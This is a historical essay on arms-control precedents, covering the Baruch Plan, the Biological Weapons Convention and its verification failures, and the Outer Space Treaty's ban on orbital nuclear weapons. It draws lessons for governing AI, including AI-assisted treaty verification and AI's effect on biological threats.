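Baruch's plan kept the authority but left much of the mining and refining to private companies, subject to the authority's inspection. It added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, which might include an atomic attack. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto its decisions, but Baruch insisted that no country should be able to use its veto to escape punishment over atomic weapons.

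Several Americans thought the dispute over removing the veto was a distraction. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, argued that if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to act against it without a vote, even by declaring war. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann made similar objections. The threat of war was the only serious penalty for a great power, and it would be no more or less credible with the veto than without it. But Baruch had told the American public that removing the veto was vital, so he found it hard to compromise. Moscow could count on very few votes at the United Nations, so giving up the veto would have left it at the mercy of an American-led majority.

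The order of steps mattered more. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would first open its territory to a survey of its uranium and other resources, and the United States would give up its bombs much later. Wallace observed that the Soviets had only two cards to play, American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium, and that Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. But the Americans also had reason to fear giving up too much too soon. Oppenheimer and the other consultants warned that even America's theoretical knowledge could help a rival build weapons faster.

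Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a plan that put disarmament first. Countries would promise not to make or use atomic weapons, and would destroy any they had within three months of the treaty taking effect. One committee would organise exchanges of scientific information and another would monitor compliance, both under the Security Council, where the veto would remain. Each country would punish violators under its own law. The United States would therefore soon have to disarm, while the Soviet Union could continue its secret bomb project with little fear of detection or punishment.

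A ban agreed before anyone had a bomb would have avoided part of this dispute, because neither side would have had weapons to give up, but inspections would still have frightened Stalin.

In December 1946 the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The abstentions were widely understood as a veto, because the plan could not work without the Soviet Union. The Soviets tested their first bomb in August 1949, and by 1959 the superpowers had more than 10,000 warheads.

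### Why international control failed

Historians disagree about whether the American offer was sincere. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* calls it "an early, serious attempt" at control, while the historian Shane Maddock suspects that Baruch designed it as propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe think the consultants meant what they wrote, but that by mid-1946 the administration had lost whatever hope it had and was negotiating for show. Many officials wanted to keep the bomb because the United States had sent most of its army home and could not defend Europe against a Soviet invasion without it.

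Secrecy also made officials too confident. Groves insisted that the Soviet Union lacked the industry and the good uranium to build a bomb soon. Szilard and others had disagreed during the war, but secrecy rules kept them from making their case. Few people knew how small the American arsenal was. A military plan from January 1946 called for 196 bombs, but the country had only about seven at the end of that year.

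Another explanation is that Stalin would have rejected any plan. He had committed himself to a Soviet bomb after Hiroshima and did not want foreign inspectors in his country. Gromyko said 40 years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up the bomb. This explanation is probably right, but the 1946 vote is poor evidence for it, because Stalin had good reasons to reject Baruch's terms even if he would have accepted fairer ones, and nobody offered him any. Historians have also studied Soviet archives much less than American ones.

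Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that several causes would each have been enough to prevent an agreement. They emphasise the problem that Coe and Vaynman later modelled, in which inspections thorough enough to reassure one side would expose the other to attack. The growing quarrels over Poland, Germany and Iran and the discovery of Soviet spies made this problem worse. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have changed the result. A different result might have required Stalin's death in 1945, or two superpowers of roughly equal strength.

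The idea of international oversight persisted after the negotiations ended. Los Alamos National Laboratory says the Baruch Plan influenced nuclear safeguards, the checks that keep civilian material out of weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, carries out these checks by inspecting plants that countries own, an arrangement the consultants of 1946 had thought inadequate.

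### Lessons for AI

Szilard interests people who worry about AI because he seems to have foreseen a dangerous technology and made it less dangerous. Katja Grace checked that story in a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from AI and announced the study in *New report* (2015). According to Hatz, Grace found that Szilard had limited or ambiguous success at best. But his campaign probably encouraged later censorship and made physicists more aware of how others might use their work.

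Ord is more pessimistic about secrecy. Soviet spies obtained perhaps 10,000 typed pages on the bomb, which probably saved their country a year or two. The most valuable secret was that a bomb could be built, and the Americans revealed that at Hiroshima. Ord estimates that even an AI company as secure as the wartime bomb laboratory would keep its key ideas secret for only two months to two years. He therefore argues that developers should work on safety from the beginning, rather than count on a lead over rivals to give them time at the end.

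Zaidi and Dafoe find it somewhat encouraging that the US government considered giving up its atomic monopoly at all. They think radical plans can become respectable when a technology is frightening enough and ordinary politics seems to have failed. But support for such plans may be shallow. In an American poll in October 1945, 67 percent wanted the great powers to agree never to use atomic bombs in war, while only 17 percent supported international control through the Security Council.

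Besides the role of private companies, they list other reasons to doubt that the history applies to AI. Everyone had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima, but AI has produced no comparable disaster. A country also gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can retaliate after any attack, while nobody has identified a similar point at which more powerful AI stops being an advantage.

In her 2025 review of 43 works that compare the two technologies, Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful despite such differences, because it gives people a vocabulary for discussing deterrence, shows them plans that failed, and makes bold proposals easier to discuss. Many of the works examine the idea of an IAEA for AI, and most of those stress its limits, including the IAEA's own trouble with enforcement. Even the chip controls in several proposed AI treaties would leave a gap, because trained models,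 unlike uranium, can be copied. Hatz selected works that draw lessons from nuclear history, so her sample favours people who already find the comparison helpful.

Hatz cites an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that rivals will not accept a plan that locks in one country's lead, as the Baruch Plan appeared to do. This seems to be the lesson that carries over best to AI. Boudreaux and colleagues point out that the superpowers agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons only after each could destroy the other. The superpowers' ban on nuclear weapons in orbit also dates from that period. If that is the pattern, countries that are roughly level in AI are more likely to reach an agreement than a leader and a rival that expects to catch up.

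## Biological weapons and a treaty without inspectors

In 1969 the United States gave up its biological weapons without waiting for a treaty to protect it, as it had insisted on doing with its atomic bombs in 1946. Biological weapons use bacteria, viruses or other organisms, or the toxins that organisms produce, to harm people, animals or crops. Japan had used them in China during the Second World War, and the American, British and Soviet armies had all worked on them too. The American decision led to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972, which was the first multilateral treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction, according to *Biological Weapons Convention* by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA). The convention has never had inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it for most of its first two decades.

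### Why Nixon gave up germ weapons

In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, Nixon (1969) warned that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. He renounced all of them, including those meant only to incapacitate, and limited research to defence. He kept chemical weapons, promising only that the United States would not use them first.

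Policy on chemical and biological weapons diverged partly because officials had begun to consider them separately. Declassified papers in the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* show that the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for an immediate review of both programmes and then objected to the usual abbreviation, CBW, because it lumped them together. At a meeting in October 1969, officials also asked for a clearer distinction between offensive and defensive research, and governments still disagree about where to draw it.

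Germs looked like a poor weapon for a superpower. They take days to make soldiers ill, which is too slow to stop an attack, and their effect depends on the weather. A contagious disease could also spread to the army that released it. Experts who met in Massachusetts to discuss American policy judged that germ weapons added nothing to the nuclear deterrent. They thought a small chemical stockpile in Europe might be reasonable, however. Nixon seems to have agreed about germs. His speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying that the country would never use them and would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons.

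But the weapons could have been useful. Nixon ended the programme just when it "had finally reached fruition" after 25 years of work, according to *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology. Trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that a cloud of germs could infect people across a very large area. This success may even have been a reason to stop the programme. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger, argued that germ weapons could give poorer countries a cheap way to kill on a nuclear scale, and that they could learn how from American research. The United States already had nuclear weapons, which few other countries could afford, so it had an interest in stopping a cheap alternative from spreading.

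Nixon did not mention this motive in public. He spoke of setting an example, and in the written version of his announcement, Public Papers of the Presidents' *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), he promised that American intelligence would keep watching other countries' germ programmes so that no enemy could surprise the United States. American intelligence missed most of the Soviet programme for 15 years.

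Nixon extended the ban to toxins in February 1970, after officials disagreed about whether to class them as chemical or biological. The army then destroyed its stockpile over about three years. But an official at the CIA kept roughly 11 grams of shellfish toxin in defiance of the order, and Congress found out only in 1975. Even a government that intends to comply may not know everything its agencies have kept.

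Britain had already proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. The Soviet Union and its allies insisted until March 1971 on banning chemical weapons at the same time. That August, the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts. The convention opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. The Soviet Union had long opposed foreign inspections, and the United States had less reason than usual to demand them, since it had decided to give up its biological weapons whatever others did.

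### What the convention forbids

In Article I, the treaty's central provision, each party promises never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventing disease, for protection or for other peaceful purposes. The ban therefore depends on purpose. A laboratory may grow a little anthrax to test a vaccine, but a government could not justify storing tonnes of it. The Chemical Weapons Convention later took the same approach. Article I also bans weapons and equipment designed to spread such agents for hostile purposes, with no exception for peaceful uses.

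The article covers agents "whatever their origin or method of production" and does not list forbidden germs, so a virus designed in 2030 would fall under it without an amendment. This makes it the part of the convention that works as a preemptive ban. Musk's hypothetical virus that kills everyone would be illegal for a state party to make as a weapon. It is less clear whether a state could make a small sample to study a defence, because the treaty permits protective work but does not define it.

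In September 2001 The New York Times showed how broadly a government could interpret this exception. American agencies had secretly built copies of a Soviet germ bomblet and assembled a small production plant from commercial parts to see whether terrorists could do the same. They were also planning to reproduce a modified anthrax strain that Russian scientists had described. American officials considered all of this defensive, but they would probably have called the same projects violations if they had discovered them in Iran.

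Article I has other gaps. It doesn't mention research, although the British draft of 1969 would have banned research aimed at making weapons. It also doesn't mention use, because the Geneva Protocol already covered that. But the parties agreed in 1996 that using a biological weapon would violate the convention too.

Article II gave each party nine months to destroy its weapons or convert them to peaceful uses. The treaty provided no inspectors to check that they did, and did not even require countries to declare what they had. In 1975 the Soviet Union announced that it had no such weapons.

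Under Article III, parties may not transfer biological weapons to anyone or help anyone make them. But under Article X, they promise the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. For decades, exporting countries have cited Article III when refusing to sell laboratory equipment, and importing countries have cited Article X in response.

Article IV requires each government to prohibit and prevent the same activities on its own territory. It is the only article that covers companies, terrorist groups and individual biologists, and only through national law. Many governments were slow to act on it, and the United States did not make possessing a biological weapon a federal crime until 1990.

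A country that suspects a violation can ask for consultations under Article V or complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI. The Council may then investigate, and the parties have promised to cooperate. But the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each veto an investigation. They can use the veto to protect themselves and their allies, as the Soviet Union, the treaty's worst violator, could have done in the 1970s and 1980s.

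Nobody used Article VI for 47 years, until Russia complained in October 2022 that the United States was supporting biological weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories. The United States and Ukraine denied this. Russia asked the Council to set up a commission of inquiry, but only Russia and China voted in favour. The United States, Britain and France voted against and the ten other members abstained, so the proposal would have failed even without the vetoes. A second danger of a complaints procedure, as this episode shows, is that a government can use it to spread an accusation for which it has little evidence.

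### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union had signed the convention and was about to ratify it when its leaders approved a large expansion of their biological weapons programme. In 1974 they created Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian organisation for making medicines and vaccines. It did make some, but its main purpose was to develop biological weapons using the new methods of molecular biology. It worked alongside older military laboratories, while other institutes studied diseases of crops and livestock.

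Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, said that it employed more than 30,000 people at about 40 sites, and that the whole Soviet programme employed some 60,000. The US programme had employed a few thousand in the 1960s. At Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, Biopreparat built a factory that could have produced hundreds of tonnes of anthrax in a war. At Koltsovo in Siberia, its scientists worked on smallpox in the 1980s, after the World Health Organization had declared the disease eradicated. Alibek was promoting a book, and some of his claims about particular experiments are disputed, but other defectors, Western visitors and documents have confirmed that the programme was huge.

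Many Soviet officials seem to have believed that the Americans were cheating too. Alibek said he believed it until December 1991, when he toured American sites, including the old factory at Pine Bluff, and found no sign of a weapons programme. Inspections might have corrected the mistake years earlier, but they might not have changed Soviet policy, since the military also wanted the weapons for their own sake.

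Western governments learned the size of the programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and defected to Britain in 1989. Britain and the United States raised his evidence privately with Mikhail Gorbachev rather than taking it to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. They did so partly because they did not want to weaken Gorbachev while he was ending the Cold War. In January 1991 American and British experts visited four of the sites. Their hosts told them that the work was defensive, but the visitors saw equipment and test chambers that did not fit that explanation.

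### The anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, at least 66 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. Anthrax is mainly a disease of livestock. People can catch it by handling or eating infected animals, but breathing in spores causes the most lethal form. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a military laboratory in the city, and Washington raised the matter in March 1980, during the BWC's first review conference.

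The two sides argued for more than a decade. Meselson found the Soviet account plausible after Soviet doctors presented it in the United States in 1988. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he was able to check it, and he took a team to the city in 1992. They published their results in Science in 1994 as *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*.

The KGB had confiscated most of the hospital records, so the team reconstructed the outbreak from other evidence. It obtained a list of the dead that the state had drawn up to compensate their families, and compared it with gravestones and surviving hospital notes. The sociologist Jeanne Guillemin interviewed relatives and friends to find out where each victim had lived and worked, and where they had been in the first days of April. Two local pathologists had hidden notes and tissue samples from 42 autopsies. These showed bleeding in the lymph nodes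 of the chest, which is typical of people who have inhaled anthrax rather than eaten it.

Meselson and his colleagues then mapped where the victims had been during the day. Most had been in a narrow strip that ran from the military laboratory about four kilometres south to the edge of the city. Several victims lived elsewhere but had attended an army reserve class inside the strip that week. Beyond the city, sheep and cattle had died of anthrax in villages along the same line, as far as 50 kilometres away. Records from the local airport showed that on Monday 2 April, two days before the first people fell ill, the wind had blown from the north along that line.

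Bad meat cannot easily explain this pattern. It would have made whole households ill, including children, and the cases would have been scattered among the buyers' homes. But the victims were all adults, linked by where they had been on a working day. A butcher near the laboratory might explain a cluster of cases, but not a straight line of them running downwind.

The map shows where the anthrax came from, but not why the laboratory had it. The BWC allows a country to keep some anthrax for defence, and a vaccine laboratory can also have an accident. Evidence of the laboratory's purpose came from people who had known about the programme. Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party's chief official in the Sverdlovsk region in 1979, was president of Russia by May 1992, when he told the newspaper Komsomolskaya Pravda that the KGB had admitted to him that military work was the cause. He had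 already told American officials about the weapons programme and ordered an end to all work that violated the convention.

In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's laboratories. The visits to Russian civilian sites went ahead, but the three governments could not agree on terms for military ones, and the arrangement collapsed in the mid-1990s. No outsider has inspected Russia's main military biological laboratories. The US State Department still judges that Russia has an offensive programme, which Russia denies. Some Russian officials have gone back to blaming contaminated meat for the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk.

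The Soviet Union had therefore hidden tens of thousands of weapons workers from the treaty's other parties for 15 years. Even when an accident killed dozens of people in a large city, outsiders could not establish what had happened until 13 years later, after the government had fallen.

### Why a vaccine plant is hard to inspect

A factory that grows microbes for vaccines can also grow them for weapons. Prior (2026), in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*, says the same of laboratory equipment in general, and adds that governments fear inspectors would expose drug and biotechnology companies' secrets. Biology therefore falls into the "dead zone" that Vaynman and Volpe describe.

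Biological weapons are also difficult to count. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium, and chemical inspectors can look for the large quantities that an army would need. Germs multiply, so a country could destroy all but one vial of its stock and later grow more. Most of the likely agents exist in nature, so finding one at a laboratory that studies animal diseases doesn't prove that the laboratory is making weapons. The best evidence is often indirect, such as a plant that is far larger than its products require or a "vaccine institute" that the army guards.

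Iraq is the best test of what determined inspectors can do. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN gave its inspectors the power to go almost anywhere in the country. Iraq insisted that it had done only a little defensive research. The inspectors asked foreign suppliers what they had sold, and discovered that Iraq had imported about 40 tonnes of nutrients for growing bacteria, many times what its hospitals could use. Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had made germ weapons, and revealed much more the next month, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. Iraq had claimed that its main germ weapons factory, Al Hakam, made animal feed, and inspectors had visited it without being able to prove otherwise. They had it demolished in 1996.

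So inspection succeeded in Iraq, but it took four years, trade records and a defector, in a defeated country that had no legal right to refuse. No ordinary treaty would give inspectors such powers. Still, verification of biological weapons is possible, since the inspectors uncovered the truth even though the government was trying hard to hide it.

False accusations are a danger as well. In 1981 the United States accused the Soviet Union of supplying a toxin weapon, known as "yellow rain", to its allies in Laos and Cambodia. Refugees had described falling yellow droplets, and an American laboratory reported finding fungal toxins. Other laboratories could not confirm the toxins. Meselson and other scientists found that the droplets were full of pollen and looked exactly like the droppings of wild bees, which sometimes defecate in swarms. The United States never withdrew the charge, although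 most scientists who have studied it now accept the bee explanation. A permanent inspectorate with its own laboratories might have settled the matter within months.

### The protocol that the United States rejected

In 1986 the parties began asking one another for yearly reports on topics such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks. These "confidence-building measures" are not legally binding, nobody checks the reports, and in most years about half of the parties have sent none. After the revelations about the Soviet Union and Iraq, governments wanted something stronger. A group of their experts studied 21 ways of checking compliance and concluded in 1993 that no single one would be enough, but some might work in combination. In January 1995 the parties began negotiating a protocol, an addition to the treaty that would bind the countries that joined it.

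By spring 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had produced a complete draft of about 200 pages. It would have required countries to declare their biodefence programmes, their highest-security laboratories and many of their vaccine plants. A new organisation, modelled on the OPCW, would have made short visits to randomly chosen declared sites. A country that suspected a violation could have requested an investigation of any site, declared or not, with the approval of the organisation's governing council. Host countries could have restricted what visitors saw.

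On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States would not accept the draft protocol and that no change in its wording would help. He argued that the protocol would not catch cheats, because a government could hide its weapons work at an undeclared site, or do it at a declared one and call it something else. He also argued that it would put honest countries at risk, since visitors might learn the weaknesses of American biodefences or the trade secrets of American companies. The United States had the world's largest biotechnology industry and so the most to lose. It also feared that the protocol would weaken its export controls, since a country that passed its inspections could claim a right to buy whatever it wanted.

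European governments and many arms-control specialists answered that nobody had expected certainty. A cheating state that could never rule out a visit would have to keep a cover story ready at every site, train its staff to tell it, and risk a mistake each time. By the logic of Coe and Vaynman's model, a modest chance of detection may be enough to deter cheating if the gain from it is also modest, and Nixon's advisers had thought that the gain from germ weapons was small. It was also odd to object both that visits would find nothing and that they would reveal too much. Supporters of the visits pointed out that American chemical companies already accepted OPCW inspectors, and that the visits in the draft were so weak partly because American negotiators had insisted on it.

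Both objections can be right. A visitor to a drug company might learn how it makes its best-selling product without being able to tell whether the building had ever held a weapon. The trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe is worse in biology, because an inspection that gives the same reassurance reveals more about unrelated work. The United States suggested stricter national laws and investigations of suspicious outbreaks rather than a better plan for inspections, and in December 2001 it tried to end the negotiating group's mandate. The angry parties suspended their conference for a year. China, Russia, Iran and several other countries also had serious objections to the draft, but the American refusal meant they did not have to say whether they would have joined.

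In the meantime, someone had posted anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, infecting 22 people and killing five of them. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland, who killed himself before he could be tried. A panel of independent scientists found that the laboratory evidence alone did not prove his guilt. The protocol would not have stopped him, because inspectors would have found a declared laboratory with a legitimate stock of anthrax, and the convention relies on national governments to control the people inside.

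### The negotiations of 2022 to 2027

For two decades after 2001, the parties held yearly meetings where they could discuss problems but not negotiate solutions. In 2006 they set up a support unit in Geneva with three staff members. It now has four, while the OPCW has several hundred. The Ninth Review Conference in 2022 reopened the question of verification and created a Working Group to strengthen the convention. The group was to cover seven subjects, including compliance, scientific developments and help for countries under attack.

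The Working Group decides by consensus, so any one of 189 parties can block a decision. It failed to finish its report in December 2025 and added a session in February 2026, according to CBW Events (2025), which publishes daily accounts of the talks by the independent analyst Richard Guthrie. *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) covers the next session, from 17 to 21 August. Most delegations supported the draft's general direction, and Guthrie names Russia and Iran as the two that had raised objections in recent sessions.

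The chairman, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, began by asking the delegates to approve formally what they had already accepted in informal talks. They balked at the very first paragraph, and then at others. By the end of the day he had sent everyone home to "think about if they want to be serious". The rest of the week went better, after he had divided the disputes among small groups, and on the last day he remarked on how funny it was that the United States and Iran had agreed about something. (Both had wanted more time to read a proposal.)

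By then the delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 percent of the text, but their approval of each paragraph is provisional until they approve the whole report. The remaining text contains the hardest subjects. Countries still disagree about trade sanctions, refusals to export equipment, and how far the new bodies must work by consensus. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), by two staff members of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, reports the most progress on a proposed body that would advise the parties about new science.

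On verification, the American delegation raised questions about the words "legally-binding", and India wanted any arrangement to apply equally to every country. The Working Group is no longer trying to design an inspection system. Its draft would create another group to discuss one, and the delegates were arguing about what that group might discuss. The treaty would therefore have no inspectors for years, even if the Working Group fully succeeded.

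UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention* (2026) lists the last session for 7 to 11 December 2026, which leaves five days for negotiation. The annual meeting of the parties follows on 14 to 16 December and is to set the dates of the Tenth Review Conference, due in 2027. Meyer wants that conference to be able to carry out some decisions immediately, because the next one is not due until 2032.

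Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, told the delegates in August that he was optimistic, but that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". In CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), Guthrie writes that negotiators often make their final compromises only when a deadline is close, and sometimes run out of time. He also heard individual delegates wonder whether to try another forum, such as the Geneva Protocol of 1925. The protocol has no equivalent of Article X, so using it would avoid the quarrel over exports, but it does not ban stockpiles.

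### The American proposal for AI verification

In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC and pioneer an AI verification system that everyone could trust. He did not explain how it would work. The most plausible version would search large amounts of information, such as scientific papers, satellite pictures, customs records and countries' own declarations, for signs of violations. In Iraq the decisive clue was a set of import records, and a computer might find such a clue sooner than a person would.

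Illegal programmes are rare, so even an accurate detection system would mostly flag innocent plants. Suppose that 1,000 plants around the world could make biological weapons and one of them is doing so. Suppose also that a system flags a guilty plant 90 percent of the time and an innocent one 5 percent of the time. It would flag about 50 innocent plants and probably the guilty one, so any flagged plant would have less than a 2 percent chance of being guilty. If the false alarm rate fell to 0.1 percent, that chance would rise to about 47 percent. Nobody knows how to measure these rates in reality, because only a handful of known programmes are available to train or test such a system.

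A search that reduces 1,000 plants to 51 would still be extremely useful to inspectors, who could visit 51 plants, but the BWC has no inspectors. Used alone, the system would produce suspicions that nobody could confirm or dismiss, and the yellow rain affair shows how long those can last. Other countries would also have to trust the system. Russia and China are unlikely to accept the findings of American software they cannot examine, but letting them examine it would make it easier to evade. AI is a poor substitute for an inspectorate, though it could make one cheaper and better informed.

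### What AI changes about the threat

Meyer opened the August session by citing recent reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. Scientists at the Arc Institute and Stanford University described one such experiment in September 2025, in which 16 of about 300 designs produced working viruses. These infect bacteria rather than people. The convention already forbids making AI-designed viruses for hostile purposes, because Article I covers agents of any origin. In *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, Khotcholava (2026) argues that measures to strengthen the treaty should cover AI along with threats to agriculture and equipment.

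Article I does not obviously apply to a company that releases an AI model able to help a bioterrorist, because the model is neither a biological agent nor a weapon designed to spread one. A government that knowingly gave such help would violate Article III. For everyone else, the convention depends on Article IV and on what each country chooses to put into its laws.

AI may help small groups more than it helps governments. The Soviet Union needed tens of thousands of employees for its biological weapons programme, and most people who have wanted to use germs as weapons have lacked the skill. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, and it tried to attack Tokyo with botulinum toxin and anthrax in the early 1990s. Neither attempt is known to have killed anyone, and the cult turned to sarin. An AI system that could answer a beginner's questions and spot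 his mistakes might make up for some of that missing skill, although it could not give him the manual skill that comes from laboratory practice.

According to Prior, the head of MI5, the British security service, warned in October 2026 that AI could amplify the biological threat, especially from non-state groups. Prior also says that the AI company Anthropic had reported the month before that it had blocked several apparent attempts to use its Claude model for research related to biological weapons. Some involved grant applications for bird flu work that might have had a legitimate medical purpose, and the company acknowledged that it was hard to draw a firm line. Anthropic was applying the treaty's test of purpose with less information than an inspector would have.

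A treaty with inspectors would help little against a few people in a rented laboratory, because they would not appear in any country's declaration. Controls on the sale of made-to-order DNA, safeguards on AI models and ordinary police work are more likely to stop them. Inspectors would still be needed for governments, which can build programs on the scale of Biopreparat and will also have help from AI.

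### How much credit the treaty deserves

Critics of the BWC can point to several countries that developed biological weapons after signing it. The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official copies, ran the largest germ weapons programme in history. South Africa was a party to the treaty when it developed germs and poisons for assassinations in the 1980s. Iraq had signed the convention but not ratified it when it made its weapons. In 1989 the director of the CIA said that at least ten countries were working on biological weapons, more than American officials had suspected when the treaty was new.

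Guthrie, who has followed the convention for decades, nevertheless thinks it has had an "underlying success". Biological weapons have not spread widely, though many people expected them to, and he gives the BWC a major part of the credit. No army is known to have used them on a large scale since 1945. The State Department accuses only Russia and North Korea of having offensive programmes, though it has doubts about China and Iran.

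It is hard to know how much of this the treaty caused. Nixon gave up germ weapons before the treaty existed, for reasons that also applied to other nuclear-armed countries. Generals also dislike weapons they cannot aim. Most of the 189 parties would never have had a weapons programme, so their compliance is weak evidence that the treaty works. There is also no record of why attacks did not happen.

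The Soviet programme provides an unexpected argument in the treaty's favour. The Soviet Union spent 20 years and enormous sums on germ weapons even though it had thousands of nuclear warheads, and Iraq wanted germ weapons too. At least some governments therefore thought they were worth having, yet dozens of countries with good enough scientists to make them did not try. Cost and fear of retaliation must explain part of that restraint, but probably not all of it.

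The stigma is easier to see. *Biological Weapons Convention* notes that no government now claims to have or want biological weapons, or defends their use in war. The United States openly acknowledged its programme until 1969, but the Soviet Union and Iraq lied about theirs, and Yeltsin treated the Soviet one as a disgrace to be confessed. A country that must hide a weapon can't display it as a deterrent, train ordinary troops to use it or sell it openly, and it has to worry about every scientist who travels abroad.

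People had a horror of poison and plague long before 1972, and the convention strengthened that stigma. It also turned a moral feeling into a rule that applied to everyone, which gave Pasechnik's revelations their force. Without the BWC, Biopreparat would still have been alarming, but London and Washington could not have told Gorbachev that he was breaking his word. Shame did not stop the work in the 1970s, when Soviet leaders thought nobody would find out, but it helped to stop much of it after 1989, when the West knew about the programme and the country's leaders wanted Western approval.

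## Nuclear weapons in orbit and asteroid deflection

On 9 July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton nuclear weapon about 400 kilometres above the Pacific, in a test called Starfish Prime. According to Discover's *The 50th anniversary of Starfish Prime*, the explosion blew out hundreds of streetlights in Hawaii and caused widespread telephone outages. The damage came from an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that drives sudden currents through wires. Scientists had predicted a much weaker pulse.

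The effect on satellites, which the United States had not targeted, surprised them too. Radioactive debris from a nuclear explosion gives off electrons as it decays. High above the atmosphere, Earth's magnetic field traps many of these electrons and carries them round the planet, creating an artificial radiation belt. A satellite that crosses the belt absorbs a dose on every pass until its solar cells or electronics fail. According to The Space Review's *Remembering Starfish Prime*, about two dozen satellites were operating at the time. The electrons damaged at least six, including a Soviet one, and all the damaged ones eventually failed. National Geographic's *Why the US once set off a nuclear bomb in space* names among them Ariel 1, Britain's first satellite, and Telstar 1, an American communications satellite launched the day after the test.

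In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear explosions in space, in the atmosphere and under water but does not ban keeping nuclear weapons in orbit.

### Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 filled that gap before anyone had put a bomb in orbit. In Article IV, parties promise to keep nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction out of Earth orbit, off the Moon and other celestial bodies, and out of the rest of space. The article applies stricter rules to the Moon than to orbit, as the table shows.

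| Activity | Under Article IV |
|---|---|
| Keeping a nuclear weapon in orbit | Forbidden |
| Building a military base or testing any weapon on the Moon | Forbidden |
| Firing a nuclear missile that crosses space on its way to a target | Allowed |
| Placing a conventional weapon in orbit | Allowed |
| Building a nuclear-armed satellite and storing it on the ground | Allowed |

The Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance* notes that the treaty does not define "weapons of mass destruction", though most people take the term to mean nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Article IV applies the words "exclusively for peaceful purposes" only to the Moon and other celestial bodies, so it is hard to defend the view of some analysts that the treaty's many references to peaceful purposes ban all weapons in space.

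Both superpowers could accept the ban because orbital bombs offered little that missiles did not. A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in about 90 minutes while the planet turns beneath it, so it passes near any one city only a few times a day. A government that wanted to be able to strike at any moment would need a fleet of them. A missile in a silo can reach its target in about half an hour at any time. Technicians can also repair it, and it will not fall on a friendly country if its engine fails. Unlike the Baruch Plan, the treaty did not require either side to give up a weapon it already relied on.

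Agreement still took a decade. The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States* recounts that Western governments proposed an inspection system for space in August 1957. The Soviet Union, which was testing its first intercontinental missile and was about to launch Sputnik, refused. From 1960 to 1962 it would not restrict space to peaceful uses unless the United States closed its foreign bases for shorter-range missiles. It dropped this condition after the test ban. In September 1963 Andrei Gromyko, by then foreign minister, told the United Nations that his country wanted to ban nuclear weapons in orbit, and the General Assembly unanimously called on all countries not to place them there.

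The United States supported that resolution, although it contained no means of verification, because officials thought American tracking stations could detect launches and objects in orbit. But radar cannot show what is inside a satellite. The treaty has the same weakness. Parties may visit one another's stations on the Moon after giving notice, but they have no right to inspect a satellite before launch.

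### The Soviet system that stopped short of an orbit

The Soviet Union was already testing a weapon that nearly fit the treaty's ban. Its fractional orbital bombardment system was a missile that put a nuclear warhead into low orbit, then fired a braking rocket to bring it down before it completed a full circuit of the Earth. An ordinary missile would fly in an arc over the Arctic, where American radars could detect it, but this one could take the longer route and arrive from the south. *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026), from the American foreign policy institute FPRI, describes the system as a way to get past early missile defences.

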